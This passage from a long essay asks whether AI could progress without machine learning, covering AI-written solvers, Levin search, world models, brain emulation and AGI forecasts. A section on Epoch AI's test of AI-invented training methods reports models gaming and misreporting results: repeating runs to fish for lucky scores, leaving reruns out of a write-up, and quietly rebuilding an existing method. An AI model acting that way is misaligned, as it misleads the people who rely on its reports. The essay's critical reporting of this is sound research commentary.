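The strict test also gives an odd result here, because exactly the same rook solver would count as non-learning if a programmer had studied the same formulas and written it. Asking separately how a program was found and how it runs is therefore more informative. When it runs, the rook solver has the advantages of hand-written software. It needs little compute and no LLM, and people can read and correct its code.

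However, its discovery depended on machine learning. In a pilot study, Green and colleagues found that smaller models and the best open-weight models took longer to write specialists and failed more often. I would therefore count these solvers as progress that machine learning produced in non-learning software. They don't support the idea that AI could keep advancing if trained models stopped improving.

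Trained models that write programs weaken one objection to hand-written methods. Sutton's argument counts against parts that people have to keep adding as a program handles more tasks. Cyc's staff took decades to write about 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. Green and colleagues' agents produced 567 specialist solvers for roughly $25,000 in LLM use. The reasoners and solvers aren't equally difficult to write, but the comparison suggests that computing power can now replace much of the labour that limited the older approach.

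The agents also drew heavily on human research. Green and colleagues report that the specialists used no new algorithms, only known ones that suited each problem. SATLUTION started from five human-written solvers, and Janota and Olšák's agent from a published method. Because the models had trained on much of this literature, the experiments can't show how much the agents could have done without it, or whether they could have come up with an idea as important as clause recording if nobody had published it.

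## What a breakthrough without learning would need

An LLM wrote the rook solver, but the solver itself contains no neural network, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as AI that runs without machine learning. A team that wrote its whole program by hand could make the same claim, and perhaps a team that copied a brain could too. These would be very different achievements, and most of them wouldn't show that AI can advance without learning.

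To show that, a system would have to meet five conditions. We synthesized this list ourselves because the field has no agreed standard.

1. The system has no part fitted to data or experience, and its developers disclose any help they had from trained models.
2. The developers can identify where its knowledge comes from.
3. At equal cost, it rivals trained systems on open-ended tasks such as language, perception or long software projects.
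4. It improves steadily with more computing power.
5. It can take on new fields without experts rewriting it.

### Reasons for the conditions

The ban on fitted parts follows from the strict test, but it is hard to enforce. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), a coding agent adapts a vision model to a new task by editing the model's numbers directly. The study banned fitting weights to labels, used software to reject forbidden tools, and audited the agent's logs. Even so, 25 of 243 programs used a statistic that the rule didn't clearly distinguish from a fit. The agent also chose between edits by their scores on labelled training images, which counts as fitting under the strict test. Anyone checking a claim of "no training" therefore needs the program's history as well as its code.

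Checking whether a system contains a neural network doesn't establish whether it depended on learning. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a leading AI model wrote small networks for playing 9 × 9 Go and simple arcade games directly from the rules. Those networks were not trained, but the model that wrote them was. Developers who claim a breakthrough without learning should therefore disclose any help from trained models, because a system that could not have existed without such a model can't show that AI would keep advancing without them.

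The second condition is there because a program's knowledge has to come from somewhere. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) makes this idea precise for searches that try candidate programs and get back only a score for each. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into such a search at best halves the number of candidates left to try. The conditions are restrictive (for example, only one program can be right, and the score shows only whether a candidate matches exactly), so this isn't a general law of AI. But it is a good reason to be suspicious if a program with no training and little built-in knowledge seems to succeed after a short search.

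Systems have to be compared at equal cost because, as Case and Danger point out, even mindless brute force could solve any task with unlimited resources. Unequal costs can also make the comparison unfair to the cheaper program. ARC Prize puts the cost of NVARC, a trained system, at $0.20 per puzzle. That would buy AlexNot about 48 hours of processor time instead of 30 seconds, and AlexNot's published score doesn't show how well it would do with the extra time. A full comparison would also include the cost of building each system, spread over everyone who uses it.

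Trained systems are a better standard of comparison than people, because human scores can be hard to interpret. For example, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may have two or three equally valid answers.

The tasks have to be open-ended, meaning nobody can list in advance all the situations and concepts involved, because programs with little or no learning already do very well at tasks with exact rules. This requirement can establish that a breakthrough has happened, but it would be a poor way to decide which young methods deserve funding, since neural networks would have failed it in 1990.

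Steady gains from computing power matter because, as Sutton argued, methods that can't use faster computers get left behind. The best evidence would be scores from the same unchanged program, run with increasing amounts of computing power.

The last condition rules out systems like XCON, which would have needed new experts and thousands of new rules to handle anything but computer orders. Users may still give the system information about a new field, as long as it can work from existing manuals and contracts. If specialists first have to translate these into the system's own language, they are doing much of the work that LLMs no longer require.

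### Rules written by LLMs

Hand-written knowledge failed largely because it took too much labour, as Cyc's history shows, and LLMs have made that kind of labour much easier. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) argues that many hand-written rules were useful but too hard to maintain, because each fix tended to break something else. Weng asked a coding agent to write rule-based game players without neural networks and to keep improving them.

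One of the games was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An early program scored 387 points and then got stuck. It never missed the ball, but the ball kept following the same path and hit no new bricks. The agent found the problem by inspecting a video and added a rule to aim slightly off-centre after a long spell without points. This raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the last few bricks raised it to 864, the maximum.

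Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, using 12 games from a yearly programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs from its archive. AI agents read the rules of each game, wrote a program to play it, and revised the program after watching replays. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, came first in six games. In the other six, the agents' best results ranged from 2nd to 15th place among 114 to 323 programs.

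The agents generally did worse in games with longer rules, but rule length can't fully explain why some games are hard for hand-written programs. By the same measure, Go has shorter rules than any of the 12 games, and nobody managed to write a top-level Go program by hand.

LLMs can therefore write and maintain rules with little effort, at least when a game supplies a score. But the result is usually still a learning system. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites a program for controlling the flow of a fluid. It notes that the optimisation problem is the same as in deep reinforcement learning, and that only the form of the controller and the search method differ. People can read the Breakout program's off-centre rule, but it too was fitted to experience, because it was kept for doing well in trials.

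An LLM could also write down knowledge it already has, without any trials. Cyc's 25 million common-sense rules cost about $200 million. If an LLM could produce a rule for one cent, the same number would cost $250,000. The finished program might contain nothing that was selected by its score. However, its knowledge would come from the LLM's training, so it would be a readable extract from a learning system.

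Checking the rules would be harder than writing them. Green and colleagues think agents can safely write specialist software if a program can measure the software's performance and efficiently check its results. A solver's proof meets this requirement, but no proof checker can decide whether "people love their children" is true often enough to rely on. A program can find contradictions between rules, but consistent rules can still be false. A person or another LLM would have to judge them, so the approach would again depend on human labour or machine learning.

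Perception is another obstacle. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test that AlexNet won, by writing Python code without a neural network.

### Searching through all programs

People could have a computer search for a clever program instead of writing one themselves. A very general method for this has existed in theory since 1973, when Leonid Levin published what is now called universal search.

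*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces Levin's method with an example of two programs that might solve a problem. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's method extends this to every possible program. A program *l* binary digits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so shorter programs get more.

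*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that an ordinary computer can run:

1. Set a time limit of *t* steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ *t* digits, shortest first, for a number of steps proportional to *t* × 2⁻ˡ.
3. Check each answer, and stop if one is correct.
4. Otherwise, double *t* and start again.

If some program of length *l* can find and check a solution in *T* steps, universal search finds a solution in at most about

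2ˡ × *T*

steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that the method is effective only with a fast way of checking answers, because most programs produce nonsense.

For a program of 10 binary digits, the factor 2ˡ is about a thousand. For a program of 100 digits, only enough to store about 12 typed characters, it is about 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 32,000 years to run 10³⁰ steps, and the search would take that long even if the program itself finished in one step. Doubling the computer's speed would let the search reach programs just one digit longer in the same time. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person would need up to 10⁹ digits.

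The factor depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so theorists treat it as a constant and can still call this search optimal. Levin points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that the concept of optimal search ignores constant factors "completely". He concludes that people must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing built in. In systems like AlphaProof, a trained model does the guessing.

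Hutter removed the multiplying factor. His algorithm also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, then runs the fastest program it has found. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus a fixed start-up time. But the start-up time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the bounds on it "tremendous". He adds that the method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include most of language and perception.

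A more selective search can do better if the scores guide it. In one family of problems that Silva analyses, a program has 20 unknown settings with two options each. The best search needs 11 tries on average if the score can improve one setting at a time, but about 524,000 if it improves only when all 20 are right. Neural networks are easier to search than programs because a small change in the weights usually changes the loss only slightly, whereas a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Backpropagation also supplies a separate correction for each weight.

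Silva also built a search engine with no trained model and no library of earlier programs. It found short programs that correctly predicted the hidden part of 2,383 out of 3,914 number sequences, or 606 out of 2,095 when duplicates are counted only once. One of the programs is 74.5 digits long, far too long for blind search to find. The engine can find programs of this length because it tests fixed families of programs and works out parts of others directly from the data, but it misses short programs that neither method covers.

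Even a successful search of this kind would often count as learning. If the computer keeps a program because it reproduces the first 500 terms of a sequence, and then uses that program to predict the next term, the program is fitted to those terms. The search avoids learning only if an exact check covers every case, as with the sorting procedures described at the start.

### Exact models of the world

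LeCun wants machines to learn their world models, which predict what each action would do, but people can also write such models by hand. If s is the current state and a is an action, the model is a function f that gives the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

A planner uses f to compare sequences of actions, takes the first action in the best one, observes the result and plans again. If people write both the planner and f, nothing in the system needs training.

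Weng's agent used this method for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors. Rules for a rhythmic gait had scored about 3,160. The agent then added a planner that tested dozens of small changes to the gait before each step, and the score rose above 6,000, within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. However, the planner had a copy of MuJoCo, the physics simulator the robot was running in, so it had a complete description of the robot's world that people had already written.

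A breakthrough without learning would need someone to write a model of a kitchen or a company, which nobody has done. Engineers can write one for a satellite's orbit or a car of known weight, but the equations of motion don't specify how slippery a particular floor is. A robot could estimate that from its own movements, but this would be learning, as it is when cruise control estimates a truck's load.

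LLMs could write the model too. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* cites several projects in which language models write world models as programs, including coding agents that work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. It also mentions a training-free method that does well on these games by systematically exploring a graph of their states. This suits a small game in which the same states recur, but a robot in a busy kitchen will hardly ever see exactly the same state twice.

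An approximate model may predict the next second well enough but be useless for predicting the next hour. If each predicted step multiplied an error by 1.1, an error of one millimetre would grow to about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. Frequent replanning helps a robot keep its balance, but it doesn't help much with a decision whose consequences appear months later.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a verifier would use a mathematical model of the world to check that an AI system's behaviour meets a safety specification. The guarantees would be only as reliable as that model. The proposal allows trained systems, so it isn't a plan for AI without learning.

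Exact models are therefore a good foundation for non-learning AI where people have already worked out the rules, but they haven't done so for most of the open-ended tasks in the third condition. For example, no equation predicts how a customer will react to an apology.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation could provide general intelligence without anyone having to understand it first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. An LLM trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would have the memory or could report that it didn't.

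The brain acquired that memory through learning. Decades of experience have shaped an adult's brain, so an exact copy is full of parts fitted to that experience, even if no company ever ran a training algorithm. Emulation would fail the first condition, though it would still matter a great deal to anyone who only wants to know whether AI could advance without today's training methods.

Making the copy also involves machine learning. Researchers use trained models to trace neurons through the microscope images, and they tune simulated neurons to match recordings from living ones. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is more explicitly a learning project. Scientists will train it on data they plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

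The largest completed map, published in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. The mappers' next targets are small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

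| | Neurons in the brain | Largest detailed map | Notable simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain and nerve cord | whole brain, reproducing parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

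The simulations are much less complete than their neuron counts suggest. A group at UC Berkeley published the fly simulation in 2024, using the real wiring of a female fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that when the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The mouse simulation, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and includes 26 billion connections across 86 brain regions.

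For the human simulation, researchers at Fudan University in China estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate.

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the nervous system of the mapped fly. Mapping it would take about 1.4 million samples the size of the largest sample mapped so far, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent maps of young zebrafish at around $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

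Costs are falling quickly, though. A 2023 estimate put human proofreading alone for a complete mouse brain map at $7–21 billion. The Asimov Press essay argues that new methods could produce the whole map for $100 million in about five years. The essay considers it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

Even with a perfect wiring map, a working brain emulation would need to reproduce neuron behaviour accurately, include the effects of hormones and other signals, and change its connections with use. No existing model does all of this. The copy could form lasting memories only if its connections changed, which would also mean it kept learning.

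Announcements can make the field look further ahead than it is. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says the brain model's published code builds on the 2024 research, and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the connection to the body. In September hobbyists used the new fly map to play Doom. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that the developers chose which cells would trigger which commands, so a digital fly was not deciding to shoot.

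### Five existing systems

None of the systems described earlier comes close to meeting all five conditions.

| System | No fitted parts | Known source of knowledge | Rivals trained systems on open-ended tasks | Gains from more computing power | Moves to new fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nearly | Yes: chess experts | No | Yes, at chess | No |
| Modern SAT solver | Mostly | Yes: the formula and human research | No | Partly | Partly |
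| HAGeo | Yes | Yes: hand-written rules and heuristics | No | Partly | No |
| AlexNot | No | Yes: hand-written building blocks and each puzzle's examples | No | Not shown | Partly |
| AI-written specialist solver | No | Yes: an LLM and sample formulas | No | Partly | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. A SAT solver can work on chips, timetables or software packages without changes to its code, but someone must first express each problem as clauses. Many developers also tune their solvers on old formulas, so SAT solvers score no higher than "mostly" for having no fitted parts. AlexNot fails the ban on fitting only because its puzzles require it to infer a rule from examples. Its developers also disclose that Claude helped with the code.

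The specialist solver would score differently if the agent that writes it counted as part of the system. The agent can produce a solver for another family of formulas without an expert's help, and it does better with several attempts. But the system would then include an LLM, so it would not qualify as non-learning.

HAGeo is the only program in the table with a clear "yes" for having no fitted parts, and it works only on school geometry. Every program is marked "no" for open-ended tasks, although these programs are among the best of their kind.

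### Two imagined announcements

Suppose a university group releases a general problem-solving program written by hand over eight years. It includes a grammar and dictionary of English, a reasoner and a planner. The group publishes the complete history of the code, which shows no automatic tuning and no help from LLMs. The program gets its facts from the manuals and specifications that come with a job. It translates them into logic and treats them as premises, so users can trace any conclusion back to particular sentences. Using documents this way isn't fitting, because the program doesn't select premises by how well they perform on examples.

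Independent testers then give it 200 long, unpublished software projects. With $50 of computing per project, it completes 61, while the best trained agent completes 58 for the same money. It completes 70 with $100, 79 with $200, and 88 with $400. The testers next give it a hospital's staffing rules and a shipping company's contracts, and it again does about as well as the trained agent, with no changes to its code. This would meet all five conditions.

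Suppose a start-up advertises "the first expert AI with no machine learning". Its product consists of two million readable rules, runs on a laptop without a neural network, and beats the leading LLMs on a tax-advice exam at a thousandth of the cost. But according to its technical report, an LLM wrote the rules, and a program kept those that raised the score on past exam papers.

The product therefore has fitted parts, and most of its knowledge comes from a trained model. One exam with a fixed syllabus is not an open-ended task. A faster laptop would speed up the product's answers but not improve them. To advise on employment law or keep up with next year's tax changes, the company would have to get new rules from the LLM.

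## What this means for AI forecasts

Most published AI forecasts don't account for a program like the imagined university group's. Forecasters usually extend trends in how much computation goes into training, how efficiently developers use it, and how well the resulting models score. A program that nobody trained would use no training compute, so it wouldn't appear in the first two trends. How much this matters depends on how likely such a breakthrough is and how soon machine learning would match it.

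### Forecasts built on training compute

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her "biological anchors" report estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Suppose a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up and learning an adult's skills takes roughly

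10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

This was near the bottom of her range, and 10⁴¹, her estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, was near the top. She put most of her weight in between, on estimates of what it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then worked out when somebody could afford it as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

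The timing part comes down to a short formula. Suppose AGI needs G times as much training as today's largest models, training compute grows by a factor c each year, and better algorithms make each operation count for a times as much each year. The wait in years is then

T = ln G / ln(c × a)

If the gap is a million (G = 10⁶) and compute grows fourfold a year, the wait is 8.4 years when efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, close to what Cotra assumed, and 4.3 years when it improves sixfold a year. The difference is much larger if compute stops growing. The wait is then 53 years at the slower rate and less than eight at the faster one.

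The formula assumes that some amount of training is enough for AGI, and that all progress amounts to more training or more efficient training. Cotra gave a 10% probability to none of her anchors being right, and a forecaster who thought learning would fail would have to include that doubt in this share.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Efficiency is hard to measure over many years because tests wear out. A model from 2020 scores close to zero on a test that challenges a model from 2025, which in turn gets nearly full marks on the tests of 2020. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

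score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Results from models scored on several tests put the old and new tests on one scale. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

To separate compute from algorithms, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the training method stays the same, so the differences show what compute alone buys. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. Leading models, meanwhile, gained 0.297 units a year more than their extra compute could explain. Getting the same gain from compute would have taken

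e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it, so efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

This estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to 50-fold. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold improvement, Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and an older study found threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, but it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, which may differ from how fast the best models improve.

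Algorithms account for slightly more than half of the yearly gain (0.297 out of 0.55) in Ho and colleagues' central estimates. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in ability, although he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. "Algorithmic" progress here includes better data as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

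Kaplan's data show that some of the gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's ability a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. That loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

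All of this is progress in learning. Developers changed what the models learned from and how they learned, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes they will keep finding such changes. When Ho and colleagues extrapolate the trend, the best models of October 2028 are ahead of those of late 2025 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They call this extrapolation naive because compute might grow more slowly or AI might speed up AI research. The same method, applied in September 2024 just as reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

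### What the experts were asked

The AAAI survey, published in March 2025, seems to count against such extrapolation. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus appear to have expected the first AGI to be based on deep learning. In about October 2024, their median answer to Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* was 95%. The mean was lower, at 84.8%, so some forecasters must have given much lower probabilities. For example, if one forecaster in seven answered 20% and the rest answered 95%, the mean would be about 84%.

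But all three majorities could be right about the same machine. Suppose the first AGI is a deep network that keeps learning after release, using a method nobody has yet invented, and relies on a symbolic planner and a proof checker for half of its reasoning. Scaling up the approaches of 2025 would not have produced it, half of its reasoning techniques would be symbolic, and it would be based on deep learning.

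The questions also differ in other ways. Metaculus asked what the first AGI will be like if one is built, and the answer doesn't depend on how hard AGI is to build. The survey's 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If each of those respondents thought scaling had a 30% chance of succeeding, they could all truthfully answer "unlikely".

The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Only about 260 of them, slightly over 55%, chose to answer the reasoning questions, and 79% of those said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. People who work on reasoning know the subject best, but they may also overrate its importance. It is also unclear what "half" refers to. If it means half the lines of code, Claude Code's harness might already qualify.

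Both results are old for this field. The survey came out before July 2025, when LLMs won gold at the mathematics olympiad without a formal checker, and some respondents might answer differently now.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses researchers named, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. LeCun and Sutton want to fix such weaknesses with new kinds of learning, so the survey is weak evidence of whether experts expected a breakthrough without learning.

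### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even if LLMs can't become AGI, the next paradigm might arrive soon. He disputes the common conclusion that doubts about LLMs mean AGI must be far away.

His estimate uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Imagine looking at a paradigm at a random moment in its life. There is a one-in-four chance that the moment falls in the last quarter. Transformers, the network design behind LLMs, date from 2017 and so have lasted nine years. If those nine years are at least three-quarters of the total, the total is at most 12, and a successor will arrive within three years. In general, for a paradigm that has lasted t years, the chance of a successor within x years is

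x / (t + x)

With t = 9 and x = 3, this gives 3/12, or 25%. For deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

The result depends heavily on what one calls the paradigm:

| Paradigm | Age in 2026 | Chance of a successor within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 38% |
| Machine learning, counted from the perceptron (1958) | 68 years | 13% |

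Only the last row concerns AI without learning, because a successor to deep learning could be another kind of machine learning. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one.

The formula is also based only on a method's age. People are asking about the successor to transformers now because AI is advancing quickly, so they aren't looking at transformers at a random moment. They can also see that LLMs are still improving, and a method that still works might last longer than its age suggests. But far more people work on AI now than in 2017, which Alexander thinks makes his estimate too cautious.

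A new paradigm as important as the transformer could appear in 2029 and still not lead to AGI. It could also take years to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers ready. That is a fair answer for methods that run well on today's chips. But he dates deep learning from when it began to work, decades after people had the basic ideas. If its successor is now at the stage neural networks had reached in 1970, it would be much further off than his formula implies.

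His other argument is stronger because it doesn't need the formula. While LLMs keep improving, AI companies have little reason to pursue anything else. If LLMs stall, the companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from about where it stopped. An Astral Codex Ten reader makes a similar point that continual learning would be less useful to a company that trains a new model every couple of months.

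The arrival of reasoning models fits this picture. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and links this roughly to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The change made the trend steeper without interrupting it. But this is one case, and developers could build reasoning models directly on existing LLMs. A method that needed different chips or data might cause a long gap.

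### A breakthrough that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects a new paradigm, but he thinks it could completely upset the trend. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses a scenario in which a small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to get that far. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the system he has in mind as "brainlike AGI", a qualitatively different next generation.

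Cotra's lowest anchor shows why little compute might be enough. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running at full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. If the brain's way of learning can run on chips with roughly that much compute, many companies and universities could afford it. Nobody knows whether it can, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude.

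The obvious objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies that could make people very rich, but he gives examples of things that people could have invented many years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The suitcase shows that obvious ideas can go unnoticed, but it's weak evidence about AI, where thousands of well-paid people are looking for better methods.

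Past improvements in AI suggest that a new method would need a lot of compute at first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds that innovations of this type bring little benefit in small experiments, or even do harm. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might be 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a run of 10²⁰ operations, and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small team could easily abandon such a design before testing it at a scale where its advantage is clear. But this pattern comes from studying neural networks, and a different kind of system might not follow it.

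If Byrnes is right, forecasters who watch only the largest training runs could miss the most important system, even though it would still be a learning system.

### Can AI find the next method itself?

Alexander expects AI to speed up the search for new paradigms once it can contribute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether it can. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

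Neither method came close to matching SDPO. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When the testers accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated attempts, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Somebody therefore had to check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

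Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. This suggests that coming up with research ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, and expects that even if these improve, compute or slow real-world experiments could hold agents back.

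The test covers one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. OpenAI's own records from November 2026 are similarly mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the company's agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The pretraining team credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some members said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent.

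SDPO is a modest improvement to existing training, and a new paradigm would presumably be much harder to find, so models probably can't yet find one unaided. If that changes, trained models could do the searching, whether for new kinds of learning or for methods without learning.

### A sum with three branches

A calculation shows how much a breakthrough without learning should count in a forecast. It divides the possibilities by what AGI (here, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks) will need, and assigns each branch a probability of reaching AGI within ten years. Hybrids belong in the first two branches because they learn. The numbers are only illustrative.

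| What AGI needs | Weight | Chance within ten years | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current kinds of learning, scaled up and refined | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| A new kind of learning | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| A breakthrough without learning | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.668 |

The total is about 67%. The Lindy formula gives a 53% chance of a successor to transformers within ten years, and the 0.26 is half of that because it assumes such a successor would have an even chance of reaching AGI in time. This estimate is high for non-learning AI. The formula gives only a 13% chance of a successor to machine learning as a whole, and using half of that, about 0.06, would lower the total by one point.

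Now suppose someone finds the case for non-learning AI twice as convincing, and moves 0.05 from the second branch to the third. The total changes by

0.05 × (0.26 − 0.50) = −0.012

or about one percentage point. Even certainty about the third branch's timing would hardly matter. If a needed breakthrough were sure to come within ten years, the total would be 70.5%, and if it were sure not to, 65.5%.

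Disagreements about learning matter much more. A forecaster persuaded by the AAAI survey might give current methods a weight of only 0.25 and a new kind of learning 0.70, which would lower the total to 56%. Keeping the original weights but cutting the first branch's chance from 0.80 to 0.60 would lower the total by 12 percentage points.

An advocate of symbolic AI could reply that 0.05 is too low. With weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, the total is also about 56%, so the third branch does matter to anyone who gives it a weight of 0.30. No existing program comes near meeting the five conditions for a breakthrough, and the measured progress of solvers, though impressive, is on problems that somebody has already stated exactly. This evidence justifies a low weight, but not zero, because few people have pursued these methods with large budgets.

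The sum also leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough without learning produces AGI first, even though it wasn't needed. If such a breakthrough had an independent 3% chance of happening within ten years, it would matter only in the 33% of cases where AGI would not otherwise have arrived, so it would add just about one percentage point.

A probability of AGI within ten years combines all the ways AGI could arrive. A sudden breakthrough by a small group and a gradual advance by three large companies could contribute equally to the total, but they would leave governments in very different positions.

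### Warning signs

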